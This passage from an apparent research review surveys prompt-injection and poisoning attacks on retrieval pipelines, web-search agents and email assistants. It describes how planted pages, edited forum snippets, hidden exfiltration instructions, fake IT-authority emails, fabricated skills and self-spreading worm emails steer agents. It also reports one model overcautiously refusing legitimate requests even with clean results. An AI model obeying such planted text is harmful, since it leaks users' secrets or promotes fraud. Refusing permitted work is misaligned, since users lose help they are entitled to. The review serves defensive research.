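The seven attacks fall into three families. Instruction override adds a fixed command to the product text. CORE-review, CORE-reason and TAP use a language model to write and revise persuasive text. SRP, RAF and STS use the target model's gradients to choose a short string of tokens. The table gives results for products that the reranker had placed tenth before the attack, so none would have reached the generator without it. The figures are averages over a keyword retriever and an embedding retriever, with 200 queries for each. In the last column, the researchers held the ten candidates fixed, so the edited product could not drop out at the first stage.

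| Attack | In retriever's top 10 (%) | In reranker's top 5 (%) | Recommended (%) | Recommended with retrieval fixed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction override | 59.3 | 20.5 | 14.8 | 43.5 |
| CORE-review | 92.3 | 61.3 | 46.8 | 55.0 |
| CORE-reason | 94.8 | 67.5 | 53.5 | 49.5 |
| TAP | 88.3 | 43.0 | 40.3 | 56.8 |
| SRP | 76.8 | 4.8 | 1.0 | 2.3 |
| RAF | 76.8 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| STS | 71.3 | 2.3 | 0.8 | 1.3 |

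About 80% of the edited products were still retrieved, yet four of the seven attacks had final success rates below 15%. Yin and colleagues say that these four mostly fail before reaching the generator. That is accurate for instruction override: the fixed command diluted the product description, two fifths of the edited products fell out of the top ten, and the reranker dropped most of the others.

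The three gradient attacks differ because they rarely worked even without the retriever and reranker. In a further test, the researchers gave the ten candidates directly to the generator, with the edited product in tenth place, and it recommended that product only 1% to 2% of the time. The retriever and reranker could therefore reduce the attacks' success rate very little.

The three attacks written by a language model still worked in 40% to 54% of cases. CORE-reason did slightly better in the full system than with retrieval fixed, because its text repeats the user's query and the retriever ranks such text higher. Success also depended on a product's starting rank. For products ranked sixth before the attack, one place too low to reach the generator, CORE-reason succeeded 69.5% of the time and instruction override 29%.

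The reranker in this system was a language model that read the planted text, so an injection could work on it too. Reranking a fixed set of candidates raised attack success by an average of 16.5 percentage points, and passing on only the reranker's top five lowered it by 4.6 points. Most of the attacks' effect probably came from the reranking stage. CORE-reason's product was recommended in 79% of the cases where it reached the generator, but a generator that picked three of the five products at random would recommend it in 60%.

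### How far the results conflict

Chang and colleagues tested whether a new document could enter the results, while Yin and colleagues tested whether a product already ranked tenth would move up or lose its place after the attacker edited it. Bare commands did poorly in both experiments. A new document containing only a command unrelated to the question was never retrieved, and adding a fixed command to a relevant product often pushed it out of the results.

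They also agree that including the query's text helps an attacker. A copy of the question improved retrieval in the mailbox, and repeated queries made CORE-reason the most successful of the seven attacks. The weakest attacks in Yin and colleagues' test were gradient attacks optimised only to influence the generator. Chang and colleagues optimised only for retrieval, so the failure of the gradient attacks is little evidence of how well their attack works.

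No one has tested whether Chang and colleagues' prefix would still work with a reranker or a hybrid search, which combines keyword matching with a measure of meaning. They name both as gaps, and two other studies give partial answers.

In *When Poison Fails After Retrieval*, Nie, Li and colleagues (2026) tested three earlier attacks that plant false answers. With a plain retriever, the attacks succeeded 84% to 96% of the time. When the researchers split each document into chunks before indexing, as many real systems do, and added a reranker, success fell to between 12% and 37%. Splitting scattered the words that had made the document match the question. With the smallest chunks, the best-scoring chunk typically kept only about a third of the whole document's similarity score. The rerankers in this study were small models that return only a relevance score, and they favoured passages that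 read coherently and answered the question.

An attack designed for the whole system largely avoided these losses, succeeding 89% to 96% of the time. Nie and colleagues assumed the attacker had access to rerankers similar to the target's, which favours the attacker. When they optimised the same attack for the retriever alone, it succeeded only 14% to 15% of the time. This is the best available hint about Chang and colleagues' prefix, which is also optimised for the retriever alone, and it suggests that a reranker would stop many of those documents. The version that also contains the user's question might do better, since the question gives the reranker relevant text to score.

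Hybrid search looks like a weaker obstacle. Sung and colleagues planted a single document that repeated the full query, and it reached the top ten results for 100% of queries in one collection and 88.9% in the other. The half of their hybrid search that compared meaning used a technique from around 1990, so the result may not carry over exactly to current products. A small modern embedding model, tested separately with five planted documents, was no better at keeping them out, with retrieval rates of 100% and 98.8%. Sung and colleagues did not test whether a model would follow instructions in the retrieved documents.

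Together, the experiments suggest that planted documents are retrieved often when the attacker can guess the question and writes text relevant to it, and rarely when the attacker plants only a bare command. All of the experiments used fixed document collections, whereas agents that search the open web also depend on a search engine's ranking.

### Filters at the point of retrieval

Chang and colleagues tested two defences besides paraphrasing. One was a filter based on perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to a language model. Text assembled by an optimiser should score high, and on FiQA 100 planted documents averaged 154.1, compared with 46.6 for 100 clean ones. However, attackers who expect either paraphrasing or a perplexity filter can adapt their documents and remove most of the benefit.

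The other defence was to mask some of each document's tokens, in the hope of removing the prefix. Masking ten tokens at random left recall at 100%. Masking exactly the prefix reduced recall, but a defender wouldn't know which tokens to choose. Many of the prefix tokens were ordinary words, and the most common in the financial collection was "business".

A filter can also reject documents that match a query suspiciously well. Sung and colleagues tried a rule that removed any document containing nearly all the query's terms, weighted by rarity. It stopped every planted document that repeated the full query. On the scientific collection, a standard measure of ranking quality, which runs from 0 to 1, fell only slightly, from 0.465 to 0.440. On the medical collection it fell by half, from 0.267 to 0.134, probably because a genuine article can easily contain every word of a two-word query. A rule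 strict enough to catch documents with only four of the query's terms reduced the measure below 0.1 on both collections.

The filter in *SearchInject* (Zhou, Jing and colleagues, 2026) instead combines relevance to the query, signs of search abuse, and how much the text resembles an instruction. The researchers set its threshold to quarantine at most 0.5% of clean candidates in a calibration set. On 300 other scientific queries, the share of cases with a planted page in the top ten fell from 94% to 16% for keyword search and from 92% to 15% for hybrid search. The test payloads were new, but they came from four construction families that the researchers had already used in development, so the filter's performance on an unfamiliar kind of attack is unknown.

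Yin and colleagues tested detectors on the seven product attacks, and three existing ones did poorly overall. Meta's Prompt Guard 2 caught instruction override and one gradient attack but missed almost all cases of CORE-review and CORE-reason, the two most effective attacks. The researchers then trained Prompt Guard further on examples from 104 queries. Its average F1 score, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct, reached 96.9% on a test set with equal numbers of attacked and clean documents. They therefore describe the surviving attacks as easy to detect. But the training examples included all seven attacks, so the result shows that the detector recognises those methods on new products, not whether it would catch a method it wasn't trained on.

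The balanced test also overstates the detector's performance. With about nine clean documents for each attacked one, F1 fell to 81.2%, and 29% of alarms were false. Attacked documents are likely to make up a far smaller share of real collections. The detector flagged roughly 3% of clean documents in the balanced test. If one document in a thousand carried an attack, the same rate would produce about 30 false alarms for every real one.

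## Experiments on agents that search the web

Attackers on the open web can't see an agent's queries or measure how a commercial search engine scores a page, so they can't directly reuse the optimised prefixes that worked on fixed collections. Search poisoning means raising the rank of an attacker's page so that a search engine or search agent returns it. The attacker can promote a new page or add text to one that already ranks well, such as a popular forum thread.

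### From a question to a report

Suppose a user asks a research agent which roadside assistance service to join. The agent splits the question into several queries, perhaps one about prices and another about waiting times. The attacker doesn't know the wording, so it is hard to write a page that matches any one query, but each query gives a planted page another chance to appear. If the page had a 5% chance of appearing for each query, and the chances were independent, it would appear at least once in 12 queries with probability 1 − 0.95¹², or about 46%. Real queries about one subject tend to return the same pages. This overlap makes repeated queries less useful to an attacker with an obscure page, but it helps one who can add text to a page that keeps appearing.

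Attackers normally cannot control how search results are ranked, except where a language model reranks them. Yin, Wang and colleagues found in *The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) that larger models were generally easier to manipulate with text planted in a page.

The agent then reads the search tool's results, each of which usually has a title, an address and a snippet that summarizes the page in a sentence or two. If the agent reads only the snippet, one planted sentence can be a large part of what it learns from that source. If it opens the page, the planted text is mixed with everything else there, but the attacker has room for a longer passage.

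Follow-up searches can bring in legitimate pages that contradict the planted one. They can also help the attacker, because the agent bases them on what it has already read. If a page uses an unfamiliar term, the agent may search for it, and the attacker may have written the only other pages that use it. Comparing sources afterward puts an attacker with one page at a disadvantage but may help one with several pages that agree.

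### False content and injected instructions

A planted page can make an agent believe a false claim or obey an instruction. Only the instruction is a prompt injection, but both kinds of text arrive by passive retrieval, so an experiment with false claims can still show how often planted text reaches a search agent. The success rate in such an experiment measures how often the agent accepts the false claim, not how often it would obey a planted instruction.

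Most experiments on search agents measure whether the agent accepts an attacker's claims. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* counted reports that mentioned an invented business or product. Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, counted answers that recommended the attacker's choice, and Caville, Kayser and colleagues (2026), in *SIREN (Luring LLMs onto the Rocks)*, counted answers that ranked it first. Rall, Bauer and colleagues (2025), in *Exploiting Web Search Tools of AI Agents for Data Exfiltration*, measured only whether the agent followed an attacker's instructions. Dong, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *SafeSearch*, and Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Security of Deep Research Agents*, tested both outcomes.

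The experiments also differ in whether the planted text had to earn its place in the results.

| Study | Outcome | Placement in the results |
|---|---|---|
| *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* | Belief | Measured: a live search had to return the edited page |
| Luo and colleagues | Belief and obedience | Measured, but in a small artificial collection |
| Dong and colleagues | Belief and obedience | Assumed for the first search only |
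| Chen and colleagues | Mostly belief | Assumed for the first search and closely related ones |
| Caville and colleagues | Mostly belief | Assumed: the set of sources never changed |
| Rall and colleagues | Obedience | Assumed: the agent went straight to the page |

### Text added to pages that already rank

The May 2026 study *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* tested the open systems STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink. Each turns a question into many web searches and writes a report with citations. All three searched Google and ran on GPT-4o-mini, now an old model. The 176 questions covered 11 topics, such as cancelling a broadband contract or choosing a dating app.

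Without any attack, pages on sites such as Reddit, YouTube and Wikipedia made up 17% to 23% of the addresses the systems retrieved. In at least 10 of the 11 topics, each system retrieved the same user-written page for two or more questions. OmniThink retrieved one product-comparison video for 11 different questions. An attacker who writes on such a page doesn't need to know how a user will phrase a question.

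For each system and topic, the researchers chose the user-written page that had come up most often, then ran the questions again. Whenever the live search returned that page, their software added about 13 words promoting an invented business or product to its roughly 25-word snippet. They changed nothing on the real web, and the agent received the added words only if the search returned the page.

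With one target page, Co-STORM received the planted words in 60.6% of runs, and 30.7% of its reports mentioned the planted name. No report mentioned the name without exposure, so the share of exposed runs that led to a mention is

0.307 / 0.606 ≈ 0.51

About half of the exposed runs therefore produced a report promoting something that doesn't exist. The researchers also tried editing three pages per topic and then every page they could match in one section of a site, such as a whole subreddit.

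| System | Pages edited | Exposed (%) | Reports with the planted name (%) | Share of exposed runs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | One | 60.6 | 30.7 | 50.6 |
| Co-STORM | Three | 66.1 | 40.9 | 61.9 |
| Co-STORM | Whole section | 66.7 | 40.7 | 61.0 |
| STORM | One | 76.2 | 37.1 | 48.6 |
| STORM | Three | 87.5 | 45.8 | 52.4 |
| STORM | Whole section | 90.3 | 51.4 | 56.9 |
| OmniThink | One | 57.4 | 21.7 | 37.8 |
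| OmniThink | Three | 78.7 | 32.8 | 41.7 |
| OmniThink | Whole section | 86.4 | 20.0 | 23.1 |

Three pages worked better than one on every system, though for different reasons. On OmniThink, most of the gain came from exposure, which rose by more than a third. On Co-STORM, exposure rose by only a tenth, but use after exposure rose by a fifth, probably because the agent sometimes met the same name in more than one place. The paper calls exposure the bottleneck, which fits OmniThink better than Co-STORM. Editing a whole section gave OmniThink its highest exposure but its lowest rate of use. OmniThink passes on only the passages most similar to each part of its report, which may have excluded text from less relevant threads.

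According to the paper's abstract, 38% to 51% of reports cite the planted content. In the detailed results, that range is the share of exposed runs whose reports mention the planted name when one page is edited. Across all runs, the range is 22% to 37%.

Giving the agents whole pages instead of snippets weakened the attack only moderately. The researchers targeted three Reddit threads per topic and added about 130 words to the end of each. The full threads had a median length of about 1,000 words, and the planted words made up 0.5% to 3.9% of everything the agents retrieved. Among exposed runs, the planted name appeared in 52.5% of Co-STORM's reports, 40.6% of STORM's and 29.7% of OmniThink's. These rates were about 9 to 12 percentage points lower than with snippets and the same number of targeted pages.

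The attack's success depended as much on the topic as on the system. Almost no user-written page recurred across questions about weight-loss supplements, so an attacker had nowhere to plant text. An invented roadside assistance service appeared in 45% to 100% of reports after the agent was exposed to the planted text, depending on the system, but an invented cryptocurrency investment never exceeded 30%. After moderators of a subreddit about supplements said they were already seeing such attempts, the researchers ran another 460 questions about supplements through Co-STORM. The planted text reached the agent in 99 runs, and 46 reports (10% of the total) mentioned a compound that doesn't exist.

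These exposure rates are probably higher than a real attacker would achieve. The researchers chose target pages from the agents' own search records for the same questions, while a real attacker would have to guess from ordinary searches. They also didn't test whether moderators would delete the text before a search engine indexed it. On the other hand, they always put the text at the end, the worst position for an attacker.

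The researchers did not attack commercial systems, because that would have required posting false content on the live web. Instead, they could only count how often these systems cited user-written pages. Gemini Deep Research did so in 12.1% of its 5,157 citations, and OpenAI Deep Research in 0.4% (3 of 748). Attackers may therefore have much less chance of reaching OpenAI's system through such pages, although an agent can also read pages that it doesn't cite.

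### One unreliable site among real results

Dong and colleagues assumed that a harmful page had already reached the search results and tested how the agent responds to it. They used a language model to write 300 test cases, 60 for each of five risks: hidden advertising, bias, harmful advice, injected instructions and misinformation. In each case, a user asks an innocent question, the search tool returns five real Google results, and the software adds one fabricated website at the end of the list. If the agent searches again, the later results contain only real pages.

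Dong and colleagues ran every case three times on 17 models. In the simplest agent design, a search workflow, the model receives search results for the user's exact question and then answers. In the tool-calling design, the model writes its own queries and can search up to three times. The deep-research design splits the question into parts, searches, reviews what is missing and searches again. With GPT-4.1-mini, a 2025 model, the attack succeeded in 90.5% of runs with the search workflow, 77.8% with tool calling and 57.4% with deep research. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with tool calling, which they describe as the safest combination, gave an unsafe answer in 4.6% of runs.

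The absolute rates are high partly because of how the researchers selected the cases. They kept a case only if the fabricated site had already misled a small open model, Qwen3-8B, and the same model answered safely without it. This removes cases that could never work, but leaves a set that is harder than a random sample of bad websites. The rates are therefore more useful for comparing models and designs than for predicting failures in use. Dong and colleagues found that 380 of 8,933 top search results (4.3%) came from content farms or similar sites, which gives a rough idea of ordinary exposure without an attacker.

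In June 2026, Chen and colleagues studied endorsement, in which an agent turns manipulated material into its own recommendation. They wrote 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology, each with a target for the attacker to promote. They ran each question once with clean search results and six times with different manipulations, for a total of 308 cases for each of 13 models. The manipulated pages replaced either the top result or the top three of up to ten.

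Across all manipulated cases, the attack succeeded 0.0% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.6, 0.8% on GPT-5.4-mini, 21.2% on Gemini 3.1 Pro and 31.4% on Gemini 3 Flash. The type of manipulation mattered almost as much as the model. A single page that imitated an institution succeeded in 14.2% of cases on average. Three pages that seemed independent and agreed with one another succeeded in 24.8%, and three that cited one another succeeded in 37.2%.

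Changing only the snippet, while the page stayed neutral, succeeded in just 1.2% of cases. Chen and colleagues' agents usually received the page text as well as the snippet, and the page didn't support the claim. The 13 planted words in the forum experiment may have succeeded because those systems read only the snippet and ran on a much older model.

Some attacks also influenced answers that did not recommend the target. A second model scored, from 0 to 1, how far each answer had moved from a reference answer towards the attacker's aim. Among the failed attacks that used pages citing one another, 15.0% still raised this score by at least 0.3 over the clean run.

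Manipulated pages can still influence Claude models, despite the 0.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Caville and colleagues tested Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 on requests for ranked recommendations, such as the best hotels in an area. They saved the real pages the models had found, edited one of them and supplied the set again in the same order. An attacking model could revise its edit up to 20 times and received its target's rank after each attempt. The target reached first place in 62 of 124 trials. The successful edits worked again in new sessions 80.5% of the time on average.

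The attacker promoted a real business that the edited page already mentioned, which is easier than promoting an unfamiliar brand. The attacker could also learn from failed attempts, whereas Chen and colleagues used fixed texts. The 50% is therefore the success rate of an attacker who tries repeatedly, and it isn't comparable to a rate for single attempts.

### Cross-checking one page and several

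Luo and colleagues cite *Breadcrumbing*, a 2026 paper by Li and colleagues, as finding that agents that follow up and cross-check often dilute the effect of a single injected page. The attack becomes much more successful if the attacker can add one entry to the results of every query and make those entries support each other. Luo and colleagues give no rates for this effect. They conclude that an attacker's strength against such agents depends more on how many entries the attacker controls in each round of searching than on the total number.

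Dong and colleagues measured how much additional searches dilute an attack when the attacker has only one entry in one search. GPT-4.1-mini with tool calling gave unsafe answers about 74% of the time whether its limit was three, six or nine searches, because it usually stopped early. When the researchers made it use every search, the rate was 49.9% with three searches, 43.7% with six and 36.7% with nine. Forcing the deep-research design to search more also lowered its rate, from 59.4% to 46.2%. The deep-research design's advantage over tool calling in the main test therefore came largely from doing more searches.

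Those extra searches returned only honest pages, which isn't guaranteed on the real web. When Chen and colleagues kept the manipulated pages in the results of closely related follow-up queries, the number of searches did not predict how well a model resisted. DeepSeek-V4-Pro averaged 4.9 searches per case and endorsed the attacker's target in 9.1% of cases, while GPT-5.4-mini averaged 1.4 searches and endorsed it in 0.8%.

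In a further test on Gemini 3 Flash, Chen and colleagues varied the number of manipulated sources. The attack succeeded in 39% of cases with one source, 55% with two different sources and 77% with three. Repeating the same institutional source up to three times or moving the manipulated results up or down the list made almost no difference. An attacker who can get onto the first page of results may therefore gain more from a second website than from a higher rank. This applies to agents that read all ten results, as these did, but not to agents that open only the first few.

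An experiment by Luo and colleagues shows how honest sources can outweigh a false claim, and how an attacker can get around them. They invented 20 sets of five competing products and wrote 18 ordinary web pages about each set. An agent searched this collection in three rounds and chose the best product. Without an attack, it always chose correctly. The attacker could add three pages, each on a different website.

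When the three pages simply praised the third-best product as the best overall, the agent read them in every run but never chose that product. With only six honest pages about the set, it chose the product in 6% of runs. The researchers then tried a buying guide that agreed with the other reviews but introduced an invented performance measure, without naming the product they wanted to promote. The two remaining pages said this product led on the new measure. The agent chose it in 16% of runs with full coverage and 28% with sparse coverage.

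No honest page discussed the measure, so none contradicted the attacker. In 72% of runs with full coverage, the agent advanced the attack itself by searching for the measure by name. Limiting two of the three models to one round of searching lowered the success rate from 12.5% to 6.2%, but the difference was not statistically significant. The collection was tiny compared with the web and used a simple keyword search, so these figures show that the method can work but do not estimate how often it would succeed on the web.

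Agents that check more can still fail to recognise bad evidence. *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning* (2026) compared ten agents and found that they became worse at recognising false claims as those claims gained apparent support. Letting the agents search improved their final answers but not their recognition of poisoned evidence. Prompts that warned them to verify sources made them check more, but they rarely corrected a false claim they had already accepted.

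An attacker who controls the search tool can defeat cross-checking. *Backdoor in the Loop* (2026) trained a retriever to return a chosen document whenever a trigger was present. For at least 99.8% of questions with the trigger, the document appeared in every round of searching. The agent ran about one more round of searches than usual, but its answers were still worse. This attack requires much more access than search poisoning, but it shows that repeated searches through one compromised tool do not provide independent evidence.

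### When one web page leaks a secret

Rall and colleagues tested whether a web page could make an agent leak internal information. Their agent could fetch web pages and search a fictional company's knowledge base, which held a secret about "Project Alpha". A user asked the agent to summarize a blog post containing an ordinary passage about artificial intelligence. The post also contained an instruction, in white text on a white background, to look up the secret and include it in a request to the attacker's server.

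The agent needed no email tool or permission to upload files to send information out. It could do so with the tool it used to read the web, because a request for a web page can carry data in the address. A company that regards web access as read-only would miss this risk.

The researchers combined 89 attack templates with 12 variations, which gave 1,068 attempts per model. Grok 4 leaked the secret in 72.4% of attempts, Qwen3-235B in 28.3% and Llama 4 Scout in 14.8%. GPT-5 nano and Claude Sonnet 4 did not leak it in any attempt. Larger models were not consistently safer. Several of the most effective templates had been public since 2023, and most ways of disguising the instruction made it less effective.

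All of these models date from 2025 or earlier. Each attempt ran only once, and nobody adapted the templates to a particular model, so a zero doesn't rule out a leak to a more determined attacker. Rall and colleagues sent the agent directly to the malicious page and used no defences beyond the model's own training. They note that a real attacker would probably have to use search engine optimisation to get the page in front of the agent. The 72.4% therefore measures how often the agent complied once it was sent to the page, and doesn't account for the chance that it would never find the page.

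Newer models seem to resist instructions in search results better than false evidence. Chen and colleagues hid orders to the agent and false statements of fact in the same parts of a web page. Averaged over the 13 models, the orders succeeded in 0.3% of cases and the false statements in 2.4%. On Gemini 3 Flash, the figures were 2.3% and 18.2%. In Caville and colleagues' test, plain claims about a business's rank generally worked better than orders to the model. When Luo and colleagues added an instruction to their three promotional pages, the agent chose the product in 5% of runs with full coverage and 1% with sparse coverage. Neither rate was clearly different from the rate without an attack.

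The agent's design can also affect how often injections succeed. In Dong and colleagues' tests of GPT-4.1-mini, injected instructions succeeded in 88.9% of runs with the search workflow, 79.4% with tool calling and 9.4% with deep research. For misinformation, the rates were 96.7%, 90.6% and 77.2%, a much smaller drop. One likely reason is that a research agent processes its sources in several steps before it answers, and an instruction can get lost in those steps while a false claim is passed along as a finding. GPT-5 with tool calling followed none of the injected instructions but still failed on other risks.

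A false recommendation can also lead to harmful action without any injected instruction. Chen and colleagues tested ten cases in which a user wanted an add-on, called a skill, for the personal agent OpenClaw. Three fabricated pages recommended a skill that didn't exist. GPT-5.4-mini, which had endorsed almost nothing in the main test, recommended the skill in all ten cases and gave the exact command to install it. A user who ran the command could install whatever an attacker had published under that name.

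Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected the fabricated skill every time. But it also gave no useful answer in any of the ten cases when the search results were clean, and in eight it denied that OpenClaw or a suitable skill was a legitimate option. In a wider set of 18 cases covering three kinds of agent software, GPT-5.4-mini accepted 17 fabricated skills, GPT-5.5 accepted 16 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted none.

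## Contests and benchmarks with email assistants

An attacker who sends an email can choose the recipient, without waiting for an agent to find a planted web page or relying on a search engine to rank it. The sender also chooses the moment, such as the week in which a company pays its invoices, and can try again the next day with different wording. But a spam filter may discard the message before the assistant reads it, and every further attempt gives the filter or the recipient another chance to notice a pattern. When an attempt fails, the sender rarely learns whether the filter caught the message, the assistant never opened it or the model ignored the instruction. An attacker can narrow down the cause by practising on their own account with the same product.

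### Reading every message or searching the mailbox

Some assistants process every new message, for instance to summarise the day's mail. In that case,

exposure rate = chance of passing the filters × chance of being among the messages the assistant reads

If the assistant summarises the 20 newest emails, the attacker's message enters the context as long as fewer than 20 others have arrived since. Once the message has passed the filter, its wording doesn't affect whether it enters the context.

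Other assistants search the mailbox when the user asks a question or wants a draft. *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (2025) describes a typical design. The software computes embeddings for subject lines, message bodies and attachments, and a search can pull any of them into the context. Exposure then also depends on a third factor, the chance that the search selects a given message over others.

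A daily summary gives the attacker one chance, whereas an indexed email stays available until someone deletes it. If each question had an independent 1% chance of retrieving the email, the probability of it entering the context at least once in 200 questions would be 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. Real questions are not independent, since an email about travel expenses has a good chance of being retrieved when the user asks about expenses and almost none otherwise. Still, an experiment that measures exposure per question can make the risk over a year look much smaller than it is.

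### The LLMail-Inject contest

LLMail-Inject was a public contest in which people wrote emails intended to make a simulated email assistant call a tool without its user's authorisation. Microsoft's *Announcing the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge LLMail-Inject* (2024) describes 40 levels, each a different combination of a retrieval setup, a model and a defence. The models were GPT-4o mini and Phi-3-medium, both small and now old. Because the levels varied the retrieval setup as well as the defence, the contest tested both whether an attacker's email reached the model and whether the model followed its instructions.

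The 839 participants submitted 208,095 different attacks, an average of 248 each. Unlike attacks from a fixed list, theirs could be adapted to each defence. A contest is therefore a good way to discover the attacks persistent people can devise, including methods the defence's designers never considered.

The share of submissions that succeed is hard to interpret because most submissions are drafts. A participant who fails 247 times and then succeeds has beaten the level with a success rate of 0.4%. The winning email might work on nearly every later attempt, and a real attacker could send it to thousands of people who use the same product. Or it might have worked by luck and fail when repeated. To judge a defence, it is more useful to know how many attempts the first success took and how often the winning email works when resent.

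Contestants could also fail without consequences, while most criminals risk a blocked account or an alerted security team. But criminals can have more time and money than people competing for fun or a prize, so a level that nobody beat would not be proof of safety.

The organisers released the contest's code and all the submissions, so developers can test their defences against a large collection of attacks written by people. Stopping every attack in the collection is a useful result, but it doesn't show how well a defence would work against 839 people trying to get around it specifically.

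### AgentDojo's mailbox

The best-known fixed benchmark with email tasks is *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). It has four simulated environments, one of which, Workspace, contains an inbox, a calendar and a cloud drive. The benchmark pairs each of Workspace's 40 user tasks with each of six attacker goals, which produces 240 of the original 629 test cases. In one pairing, the user asks how many appointments they have today, and the attacker wants the agent to send out a security code. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) gives AgentDojo's total as over 900 test cases.

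After each run, a program checks the simulated accounts to see, for example, whether the email was sent. This avoids relying on a language model judge, which the injected text could also influence.

For every user task, the researchers recorded a correct sequence of tool calls. They used these sequences to place payloads in emails, files and other items that the agent would need to read, choosing places where an outsider could plausibly have written something. An agent that does the task correctly will therefore read the payload. The resulting success rates roughly measure how often agents comply with a payload they have read, and they don't show how often an agent would have found the same email in a crowded mailbox.

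In tests of GPT-4o, the main attack was a message claiming that the agent had to complete the attacker's task before the user's. It succeeded in 47.7% of cases when it addressed both the user and the model by the correct name. Leaving out both names lowered the rate only to 45.8%, but getting either name wrong cut it to around 23%. Someone attacking by email can usually avoid that drop, because they usually know the recipient's name and can leave out the model's. The paper's introduction gives a figure below 25% for attacks on the best agents, about half the 47.7% found in these more detailed tests.

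Wording mattered more. When Debenedetti and colleagues let the attacker use the most effective of four wordings for each task, success rose by about another ten percentage points. The average contestant in LLMail-Inject tried far more than four texts.

A model can also have a low attack success rate in AgentDojo because it isn't capable enough to carry out the attacker's task. More capable models were generally easier to attack, at least partly because weaker ones obeyed the injection and then failed to complete the task. To help separate inability from resistance, the benchmark can also give the model the attacker's task as an ordinary user request.

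The most effective simple defence made the agent choose its tools before it read any outside text, which reduced the attack success rate to 7.5%. This suits a request to summarise emails, since the agent can select the tool for reading mail and leave out the one for sending it. The defence can't help when the user's task needs every tool the attacker wants, as was true in 17% of the test cases. An assistant that answers mail, for example, always needs the sending tool.

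AgentDojo's attacks have since become too easy for some defences. *SIEVE* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested a defence that compares each action with a plan drawn from the user's request and examines departures more closely. Attacks against it succeeded in 0.34% of cases on AgentDojo but in 5.94% on AgentLure, a newer benchmark. The models also differed (DeepSeek-V3.1 and DeepSeek V4 Pro), so the benchmarks may not explain the whole gap.

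In AgentDojo, the user normally states what the agent should do, and the attacker injects an instruction to do something else. In AgentLure, the agent has to work out the details of the task from what it reads, and the attacker imitates those details. For example, a user might ask an agent to pay a bill, and the document might contain both the real account number and a request to send a "service fee" to another account. The agent would make both payments with the same tool, using details from the same document. Much office email resembles AgentLure's tasks, because the user has asked the agent to act on what somebody else wrote.

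### Newer models and longer threads

*LongPIBench* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tests whether injections still work when they make up a small part of a long document. In the email task, the model receives a long thread of replies and forwarded messages, summarises it and drafts a response. The attacker's main goal is to get a link into the summary. Every thread already contains the payload, so the task measures only whether the model follows the injected instructions. The model has no tools for sending anything, so any harm would depend on what the user did with the summary or the draft.

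Liu and colleagues tested six attacks on 100 synthetic email threads and report separate results for two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Five standard attack templates succeeded 0% to 3% of the time on GPT-4o and 0% to 2% on GPT-4.1. The sixth attack, in which the payload posed as a message from an authority such as an IT administrator, succeeded 69% of the time on GPT-4o and 68% on GPT-4.1. If the benchmark had included only the first five attacks, both models would have appeared nearly immune.

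Some of the summaries counted as successful attacks may be fair. If a thread appears to contain a notice from the IT department with a link, a careful human assistant might mention the link too. The clean threads can't be used to check this, because they contain no such notice. A malicious link would still endanger the user, but better resistance to injected instructions might not help, since the model may only be believing a false claim about who wrote the message.

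The newest OpenAI model in the study was GPT-5.6, which predates the GPT-6 series. The authority attack succeeded against it 61% of the time on average across four tasks: summarising email, reviewing papers, screening CVs and reviewing code. Without an attack, the attacker's preferred outcome occurred in 8% of cases. The average for GPT-4.1 works out at 83%, so the newer model was more resistant but far from safe. On Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, the average was 98%. Email was the hardest of the four tasks for the attacker on both GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, so the four-task average may overstate the rate for email on GPT-5.6.

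Liu and colleagues argue that short benchmarks make models and defences look safer than they are. They report that the same attack, with no defence, succeeds 28% of the time on AgentDojo and 98% of the time on their own benchmark. They say this attack combines the standard templates, but 98% is also the average they report elsewhere for the authority attack. The difference may therefore come partly from a more persuasive message and not only from longer documents.

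### Messages that spread themselves

An assistant that can send email could also pass an injection on. In a 2023 mock-up by Greshake and colleagues, the assistant forwarded a planted email to the user's contacts, but that email wasn't mixed in with the contents of a real mailbox.

Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024), in *Here Comes The AI Worm*, tested an attack that depends on retrieval. The attacker sends one email, and the recipient's assistant adds it to the mailbox index. When the user later asks for help with a different email, the search returns the attacker's message as background. The model then copies the malicious instructions into the new draft, along with private details from other retrieved emails. If the user sends the draft, the next recipient's assistant indexes it and the process can repeat.

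The assistant's ordinary software, not the payload, sets the email's address, so the private data goes to the person the user was writing to rather than to the attacker. Cohen and colleagues describe the aim as embarrassing users or spreading spam.

Cohen and colleagues built their own assistant and tested it on the mailboxes of 20 Enron employees, each containing 100 genuine emails and one malicious one. When the search gave the model (Gemini 1.5 Flash, now old) 20 emails as context, the full sequence of retrieval, copying and leaking succeeded about 20% of the time for replies and for drafts that the assistant expanded. It succeeded less often when the user supplied only a subject line. They conclude that the malicious email would spread to a new assistant about once in every five emails.

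However, 20 emails are a fifth of such a mailbox, so an email picked at random would be among them about 20% of the time. The search returned the malicious message hardly more often than that. In a separate test, the search returned 70% of the mailbox. A malicious email that opened with a paragraph about Enron from Wikipedia appeared in the results 77.1% of the time, slightly above the 70% expected by chance. One that opened with a friendly greeting appeared 19.5% of the time. Most of that email was instructions to a model, which probably made it unlike ordinary business mail.

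These figures support the objection that an assistant would rarely retrieve such messages from a realistic mailbox. Chang and colleagues criticise experiments that assume retrieval. Cohen and colleagues measured it, but their mailbox was unusually small and the assistant saw an unusually large share of it. If the assistant selected 20 emails out of 10,000, an email ranked at random would be among them 0.2% of the time.

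Better wording could raise that rate. Chang and colleagues got planted text retrieved reliably by adding a short optimised prefix, but they built each prefix for a question they already knew. A self-spreading message is harder to tailor because each new recipient writes about different things. However, each new copy arrives with a genuine reply about something the two people are discussing, which could help the assistant retrieve it when they return to the subject. The retrieval tests left out this effect.

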